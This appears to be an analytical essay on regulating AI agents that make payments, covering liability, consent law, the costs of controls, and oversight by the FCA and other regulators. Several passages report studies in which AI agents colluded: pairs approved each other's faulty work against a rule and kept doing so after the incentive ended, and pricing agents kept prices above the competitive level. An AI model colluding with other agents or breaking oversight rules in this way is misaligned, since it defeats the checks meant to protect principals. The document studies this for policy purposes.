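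The main comparison used 12 worlds. The agents held elections in all of them, but in six the winner decided who got the tasks, and in the other six the software assigned tasks at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality as

D = average over all days of (0.5 × G_tasks + 0.5 × G_energy)

where each G is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. D was 0.085 higher when the winner assigned the tasks. The difference was 0.122 with GPT and 0.047 with DeepSeek. Of the 400 ways to relabel the worlds within each model family, ten gave a difference at least this large in either direction, so p = 0.025, exactly the limit the researchers had set in advance.

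Nearly all of the increase came from energy and very little from the number of tasks each agent got. The elected leaders gave themselves more of the tasks, but giving them this power also had benefits. Their worlds had about 2.7 fewer days with unassigned work, and the longest period in which an agent got no task was 1.5 days shorter.

Twelve further worlds each changed one feature. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference, and all the agents still ran out of energy. When running out of energy no longer had consequences, transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1, although the agents kept competing for tasks. The agents responded more to what the software enforced than to the wording of their instructions.

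Zhang and Shang argue from these results that governance cannot be only an external layer added after deployment. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the power to assign work affects who ends up with resources. It did not test timing, because no world changed its rules during the experiment. A direct test would let elected leaders assign tasks for ten days, switch to random assignment, and compare the outcome with worlds that had random assignment throughout. If inequality soon fell to the level in those worlds, the late rule would have worked.

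Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, came closer to such a test. Pairs of agents checked each other's work, and a rule allowed them to approve it only after seeing a complete log. The log never fit through their message channel, but they usually earned more by approving the work anyway. Pairs that never had this reward followed the rule. Once a pair had twice approved each other's work against the rule, Cahyono saved its history and replayed it with different remedies. When the reward stopped and the agents knew it, pairs on the three models tested still broke the rule in 56%, 97% and 100% of rounds. A new penalty had no significant effect.

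But two late remedies worked immediately. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behavior completely. Removing the original cause also worked. Once complete logs fit through the channel, the agents read them and rejected nearly all the faulty work. A firm can use both remedies on its own agents, but it cannot erase the memory of a supplier's agent. The experiment's task also involved no payments.

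### Reasons to wait

An early rule can lock in the wrong design. AP2 launched in September 2025 with an "intent mandate" and has already replaced it. If a law had required intent mandates, developers would now have to choose between following the law and using the better version. Economists also do not know what some controls should look like. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask whether a broken contract should stay on an agent's record forever. Permanent records help others avoid dishonest agents, but in some models trade works better when old records disappear.

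Waiting to add controls is safer if problems show up while someone can still fix them. *Emergence World* (2026), which ran simulated societies of ten agents for 15 days, lists as an open question whether the first hours or days of a deployment can predict where it will end up.

Fixed costs favor large companies. If the required checks cost $200,000 a year, a payment company that handles a million payments a year would spend 20 cents on each, nearly four times the average x402 purchase. A company that handles a billion would spend 0.02 cents on each. Large companies, which can most easily afford the checks, are also likely to help write the standard.

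Controls can reduce privacy as well. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one basic credential to stop anyone from posing as many people, and Tomašev and colleagues mention a project that scans irises for this purpose. A system that links every small purchase to an identified firm could also show competitors what the firm is working on. Cryptography can help, for example by letting an agent prove it has enough money without revealing its budget. A kill switch raises a different concern, because whoever controls it can exclude a rival or a critic.

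Liability could prevent some losses without a common design. Suppose the company with 1,000 agents has a 10% chance each year of a fault that costs $90,000. If the company must bear that loss, any control that prevents the fault for less than $9,000 a year is worth buying, and the company can choose which one. An insurer could require spending limits as a condition of cover and revise them every year, much faster than a legislature could.

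Some evidence suggests that agents respond to such incentives. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) simulated markets in which two sellers ran on the same DeepSeek model. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging sellers for expected damages, which rose with the harm to buyers, brought prices close to the competitive level. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, enforcement cut the median severity of collusion from 3.5 to 2.0. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, so enforcement helped even though it did not prevent every early violation.

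Liability works best when one firm causes a loss and a court can identify that firm. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people responsible for harm they could not foresee or control, and a general instruction such as "make $1 million" leaves an agent many ways to surprise its principal. When many agents each act reasonably but together cause a crash, there may be nobody to sue. Insurers would struggle with such a crash too, because agents that share a faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

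Developers can also build in a control without switching it on. A payment program could include a delay set to zero and name a group with the power to lengthen it. That would not commit anyone to a particular delay, and users would not have to persuade a whole network to change its software, as The DAO's investors did. But like a kill switch, that power could attract attackers, and the group could misuse it, so users would need a way to overrule the group before they trusted the program with much money.

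## Who is responsible, and what regulators propose

Liability encourages care only if people know in advance who will have to pay. For payments by agents, regulators and the operators of settlement systems face five questions:

1. Whose consent makes an agent's payment authorized?
2. Who bears the loss from a mistaken payment?
3. Who may connect agents to a payment system, and on what conditions?
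4. Who may halt them?
5. Who watches the whole system, across borders?

An example helps with the first two. Suppose a hobbyist who tracks ships lets an agent buy port records from Harbor Data, with a mandate to spend up to $1 per file and $10,000 in total. The hobbyist wants this year's records, but the agent buys 10,000 files of last year's records at $1 each. At one payment a second, this takes about two hours and 47 minutes. Harbor Data labeled every file correctly and delivered them all, and no payment exceeded the mandate's limits.

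### Whose consent makes a payment authorized?

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 and the British regulations that implemented it, both binding law, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in a form agreed with the bank. A signed mandate can plausibly serve as consent to a series. If so, all 10,000 payments are authorized and the bank owes no refund, even though the hobbyist wanted different files, because the consent covers the payments and not the choice of purchase.

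The hobbyist can withdraw consent to the rest of the series, which makes later payments unauthorized. The bank must normally refund those by the end of the next business day. If the hobbyist notices the mistake after an hour and tells the bank at once, the first 3,600 payments stay authorized and the other 6,400 are unauthorized. So the time to stop affects who pays as well as how much the mistake costs.

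Banks must also check who is giving the instruction. EU and UK rules on "strong customer authentication" require the payer to prove their identity with two factors of different kinds, such as a password and a fingerprint, and to know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whose identity the bank is checking when an agent starts the payment. The person could authenticate once while setting up the agent, which would then reuse a token from that check. The person could also add Harbor Data to a list of trusted payees, so that payments to it need no further authentication. Whether either arrangement is lawful depends on its details.

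The EU's exemption for small payments was designed for human shoppers. A bank can skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, but it must authenticate the payer again after five exempt payments in a row or once they total €100, depending on which limit the bank uses. If each file costs €1, the hobbyist would have to authenticate about 1,700 times under the first limit and about 100 times under the second. That would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, but it would give the hobbyist many chances to notice the wrong files.

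EU banks can skip two-factor authentication for business customers that use dedicated payment software, if the national authority is satisfied that the software is secure enough. A company's agent might qualify as such software.

US law has no general two-factor rule for payers. Regulation E, which covers consumers' electronic transfers, treats a transfer as unauthorized if another person started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. If the consumer gave that person the card or access code, the person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make them. A "person" here is a human being or an organization, so the definition fits software badly. But the payments in this case count as authorized whether the agent is treated as a tool or like a human helper, because the hobbyist either started them through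 the agent or gave it access.

For US businesses, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, governs wire transfers and similar payments. A company is responsible for any order it authorized. It is usually also responsible for an unauthorized order if the bank accepted the order in good faith and verified it with a reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on. The company can avoid responsibility for an unauthorized order by proving that it did not come from someone the company had entrusted with payments or someone who gained access through the company, but it could rarely prove this when its own AI agent sent the order.

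Article 4A relies on the law of agency to decide whether an order was authorized. An employer must honor the deals its human buyer makes within the authority the buyer has or appears to have. If the buyer carelessly orders the wrong files, the employer still owes the seller but can claim compensation from the buyer. Software cannot be an agent in this legal sense because it cannot owe duties or pay damages, so courts would probably treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. Under US laws on electronic transactions, two programs can already form a contract without anyone reviewing it. The hobbyist therefore owes Harbor Data the money and cannot claim compensation from the software.

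Davidovic and Tourpe nevertheless see a gap between payment law, which expects an instruction traceable to the account holder, and a mandate that covers thousands of payments nobody has seen. They want a broader legal concept of authorization, based on mandates that others can verify and audit.

### Who bears the loss?

The law is fairly clear when an agent stays within its mandate and less clear when it exceeds it. The table shows who would probably bear the loss on a payment from a bank account. Larger businesses in the UK and EU may have given up some of these protections by contract.

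| What happens | UK and EU | US consumer | US business |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong files within its mandate | The payer | The payer | The payer |
| The agent pays $5 per file despite the $1 limit | The bank, if the limit was part of its agreement with the payer; otherwise unclear | Probably the payer, who gave the agent access | The payer, unless the bank had agreed in writing to enforce the limit |
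| The agent keeps paying after the payer tells the bank to stop | The bank | The bank | The bank, once it has had a reasonable chance to act |

When a stablecoin payment comes from the hobbyist's own wallet, there may be no bank or similar company that owes a refund in any of these situations.

The $5 payments are hard to resolve partly because the bank may not know about the limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a US banking conference discussed how a bank might see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Mastercard and Google have developed a framework for this called Verifiable Intent. According to The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings*, it sends the user's original instructions through the payment network with the transaction. If the hobbyist's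 instructions included "this year's records", they would show that the agent made the mistake. Someone would still have to decide whether the hobbyist or the agent's developer should pay.

Card protection would not help the hobbyist much either. A US credit card customer can dispute a charge for goods the seller did not deliver as agreed, but Harbor Data delivered what the agent ordered. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most consumers tricked by fraudsters into sending an instant payment. That rule doesn't cover honest mistakes, and it is unclear whether it covers payments made when a fraudster deceives only a person's software.

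A Singapore case suggests that the hobbyist would have difficulty using the mistake as grounds to cancel the contract. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its order book nearly empty, and a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said they were irreversible. It argued that B2C2 had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. In 2020, a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Because programs had made the trades, the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software, and he had not known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake.

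By that reasoning, the hobbyist would have to show that whoever programmed Harbor Data's sales software knew it would sell to mistaken buyers. The test is even harder to apply if the seller also uses a language model, because no programmer chose how the model would respond. Courts in other countries can take a different approach.

A claim against the agent's developer would depend mostly on the contract, and software companies commonly limit their liability. A revised EU law on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. But it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a purely financial loss such as $10,000 spent on unwanted files.

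The Business Times reports that several banks are changing their user agreements to hold customers responsible for what their own AI agents do. In the same article, Richard Wormald of Mastercard says merchants generally carry the liability in online shopping, but agents may eventually have to take on some of it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) summarizes a November paper from four British regulators, which found that accountability should extend across all the companies that supply and use an AI system, and that consumers need a simple way to get redress. The paper draws on responses to a call for input and on wider research, and does not change the law.

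### Why the market may not fix it

Davidovic and Tourpe list 11 risks and, for each, who causes it and who bears the cost. Seven of them matter most here.

| Risk | Who causes it | Who bears the cost | Why the market may not correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mandates without separate instructions | Account holders and their agents | Account holders, payment providers and systems | Account holders cannot fully observe or control the agent |
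| Decisions nobody can explain | Developers and the companies that use their models | Users, payment providers, supervisors | Users cannot check how the agent decides |
| Payments at machine speed | Agents, platforms, and payment providers that fail to slow them | Payment providers, payment systems, users | Those who gain from speed do not bear all its costs |
| Poor records of authorization | Payment providers and platforms | Payment providers, users, courts | Contracts leave cases open, and the law does not fit |
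| Herding | Similar models with shared goals | Payment systems, payment providers, users | Nobody has to consider the effect on others |
| Shortage of intraday liquidity | Agents that time payments, and providers that set no limits | Payment systems, central banks, participants | Much of the cost falls on others |
| Weak security | Platforms with poor access controls | Users, payment providers, payment systems | Companies spend too little, because others share the loss |

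Suppose a company's agents sometimes flood a payment system and cause an expected $50,000 of losses a year, of which $10,000 falls on the company and $40,000 on strangers whose payments fail. A control that prevents this costs $20,000 a year. Buying it would save $30,000 a year overall but leave the company $10,000 worse off. The company would have reason to buy the control if a rule required it or made the company pay for the strangers' losses.

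The hobbyist's case is different because the hobbyist both writes the mandate and bears the loss. That gives hobbyists a reason to choose a better agent and developers a reason to sell one. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. If they did, developers would have a strong incentive to prevent errors. But people often miss mistakes that cause no visible failure, and they cannot easily compare error rates when choosing an agent.

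Davidovic and Tourpe cite a market failure to justify government intervention in each of the 11 cases they list, so the list does not help a regulator decide where to start. The argument for intervening is strongest for herding and liquidity, where nobody can protect themselves simply by choosing a better agent.

### Who may connect agents?

An agent usually reaches a settlement system through a bank or payment company, so these firms decide which agents get in. On 24 November, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, set out what it expects of these firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They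 should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

The FCA neither requires banks to admit agents nor forbids it. These expectations are not new rules, and an overview by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the FCA's position as applying existing rules to AI without adding any. Under those rules, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists fines, bans on individuals and prosecution among the possible penalties.

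The same rules can apply to technology companies. Albu reports that an agent that provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice may need FCA authorization, regardless of how its developer describes itself. Parliament decides which activities require authorization.

Major US banks have blocked or restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to The Business Times. They have good reason to be careful, because they may have to refund unauthorized payments, but they also have a commercial motive. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned from a departing FCA official, estimates that people in Britain keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain £3 billion a year, much of it at their banks' expense. A regulator therefore needs to know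 whether a bank that refuses agents is preventing fraud or restricting competition.

Public conditions for access would make that easier to judge. They could include proof of who is behind the agent, a mandate the bank can read, and a way to withdraw that mandate immediately. Mills recommends that the FCA lay the foundations for "agentic finance". The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that on 19 October the FCA promised to develop a framework with industry, other regulators and AI developers. The framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions, but the plan is not yet binding. Breeden says the Treasury also intends to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. The Bank of England wants Britain's next retail payment system to support them. Breeden fears "walled gardens" in which each AI company's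 agents work only with certain payment systems and shops.

Firms can already test some of these arrangements under the FCA's supervision. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a service that went live in September with Trussell, a British charity that supports food banks. A donor chats with an AI agent, which sets up a regular donation by Direct Debit, and the donor then confirms the payment on a GoCardless page. GoCardless, which sells bank payments, concludes that they suit agents better than cards do. Because the donor still had to confirm the payment, the test provides little evidence about agents that pay one another.

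Singapore's model framework for agentic AI, as summarized by Davidovic and Tourpe, advises organizations to assess the risks before choosing where to use agents, limit the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, and decide when a person must approve an agent's actions. It also covers technical controls and user education. The framework is guidance for all kinds of organizations and does not set conditions for joining a payment system.

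The EU's AI Act is binding but barely covers payments. Its strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not buying things for them. A shopping agent would usually fall outside the list, so the conditions on it in the EU still come mainly from payment law. *AI regulation in financial services*, a December 2025 comparison by the law firm BCLP, describes the US approach as guidance for individual sectors.

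### Who may halt them?

The payer can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, but the bank has less freedom. Under EU and UK rules, a bank can block a card or other means of payment for security reasons or if it suspects fraud, provided its contract allows this. It generally may not refuse an authorized payment that meets the contract's conditions. If the hobbyist's bank stopped thousands of identical $1 payments, it might breach its contract, because the payments were authorized and nobody had committed fraud. The bank would owe nothing if it let the payments through, so it has a legal reason not to act on its suspicion.

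The hobbyist and the bank could solve this in their contract, since the rules let a payer and a bank agree on spending limits. If they set a limit of 100 payments an hour, the bank could refuse any beyond that, and the hobbyist would lose at most $100 an hour.

Companies that use agents to sell have duties of their own. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which also enforces consumer law, expects these companies to have people review their agents' performance regularly and to correct problems quickly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FCA expects firms to control the risks of their AI systems in real time and under stress. The EU has binding rules on alerts and kill functions for trading algorithms, but neither British authority requires a particular kill switch or sets a time limit for stopping a system.

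Public authorities can halt some systems but not others. The Bank of England can give binding directions to the operators of payment systems that the Treasury has formally recognized as important. A protocol such as x402 has no single operator to direct. If an authority stopped a facilitator in its own country, sellers could switch to one abroad.

### Who watches the whole?

A British company might use an American language model to buy data from a seller in Singapore and pay in USDC through an American facilitator. The FCA may supervise the company, US authorities may supervise the stablecoin's issuer, and Singapore's authorities may supervise the seller. If thousands of similar agents began to pay the wrong sellers at once, each authority would see only part of the problem.

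Responsibility is divided even within one country. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses personal data to commit fraud on a streaming platform, which could involve the FCA and the regulators of privacy, communications and competition. These four cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four regulators will work together. In a joint letter published on 16 November (DRCF, 2026), the regulators told ministers what they expect of companies that launch such agents. Neither document merges the regulators' powers or creates new ones.

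Mills thinks the most significant change for the FCA to monitor is system-wide risks, such as many firms depending on the same models. He wants regulators to have their own AI tools to look for patterns across firms. He made seven recommendations, and the FCA's board and executives will decide whether to carry them out.

Regulators also need to hear about failures that caused no loss. The Legal 500 reports that the FCA's existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. For example, if a wallet's spending limit stopped an agent just before it repeated a mistake 10,000 times, reporting the near miss could warn others. The rules would not cover an unregulated company that builds agents to trade for stablecoins, which agents most often use to pay one another.

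In a survey that the FCA and the Bank of England published on 26 October, 80% of the 105 financial firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Surveys like this are useful for tracking how adoption is growing, but they are too slow to help during a crisis that lasts minutes.

The EU has gone furthest in overseeing technology suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and payment firms to report serious technology failures. It also lets EU authorities oversee the suppliers that the financial sector depends on most. The authorities named 19 of these suppliers in November 2025, mostly cloud, data-center and IT companies. They could add a developer of language models if enough banks came to depend on it.

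International work is at an early stage and mostly voluntary. On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Its recommendations are not law, so each country would have to put any final version into effect. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, including those in finance.

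Officials increasingly describe the problem in similar terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports on remarks by financial officials on opposite sides of the world on 16 November. They asked how to keep institutions accountable for the agents they use, and how institutions can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. These concerns match the first two of the five questions and part of the third. Even if officials agreed on them, it would still be unclear who could stop a fault that crossed several countries.

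### Do agents need rules of their own?

The main disagreement among regulators is whether rules that apply to any technology are enough.

Those who think existing rules are enough can cite what firms say they need. Mills, who helped to build part of the current framework, received 140 written submissions and found the framework sound overall. No firm argued for changing the system that makes senior managers personally accountable, and respondents wanted clearer guidance, not new rules. On 13 October, according to The Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that his priority was to make full use of the regulator's existing powers. Firms might be expected to oppose extra regulation, but the case for relying on existing rules does not depend on their opinion. A rule that a payment company must prevent foreseeable harm still applies when its software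 changes, whereas a detailed rule about today's agents could soon be obsolete, as AP2's abandoned intent mandate shows.

A special rule for AI agents would also have to define an agent. On a blockchain, investigators often cannot tell whether a language model or a short script made a payment, and 10,000 bad payments do the same damage either way. If only AI agents needed a spending limit, a company could avoid the rule by having a simple script send the payments.

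Breeden points out that nobody designed the current frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and thinks that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be necessary. Consent once meant that a person had seen the payment, or at least knew who would collect it and roughly how much. In the hobbyist's case, general payment law clearly puts the whole loss on the person who had the least information about how often the agent makes mistakes, even though the developer could test this far more cheaply.

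General rules also leave some AI companies outside their scope. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* warns of unfair competition if a general-purpose AI service influences people's financial choices without a bank's duties. Around 26% of people in the Mills Review's research trusted tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few knew that they would lack the usual routes to compensation. Rathi accepts that the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move for AI and advice, but thinks society and Parliament should decide.

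The two sides are closer than they appear. Mills finds the framework sound but recommends adapting it, and Breeden asks whether technology-neutral rules are still enough but does not reject them. Government officials on a panel at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, took a similar position. According to GALA's *Notebook From Paris* (2026), they discussed new, targeted rules but wanted them based on principles flexible enough to still apply when technology changes.

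General rules seem adequate to hold a bank responsible for the agents it runs itself. They are weaker on consent and on losses from customers' agents, where the answer depends on how a person gave an instruction. Legislators could fill that gap without mentioning AI, by writing rules for any software that makes repeated payments under one mandate. Such a rule might require the payment company to store the mandate, refuse payments outside it, stop within ten seconds after the customer withdraws it, and cover the cost of any later payments. If the hobbyist withdrew the mandate after an hour, they would bear the cost of at most ten more payments. They would still bear the loss from the first 3,600, unless the law also made the agent's developer share it.
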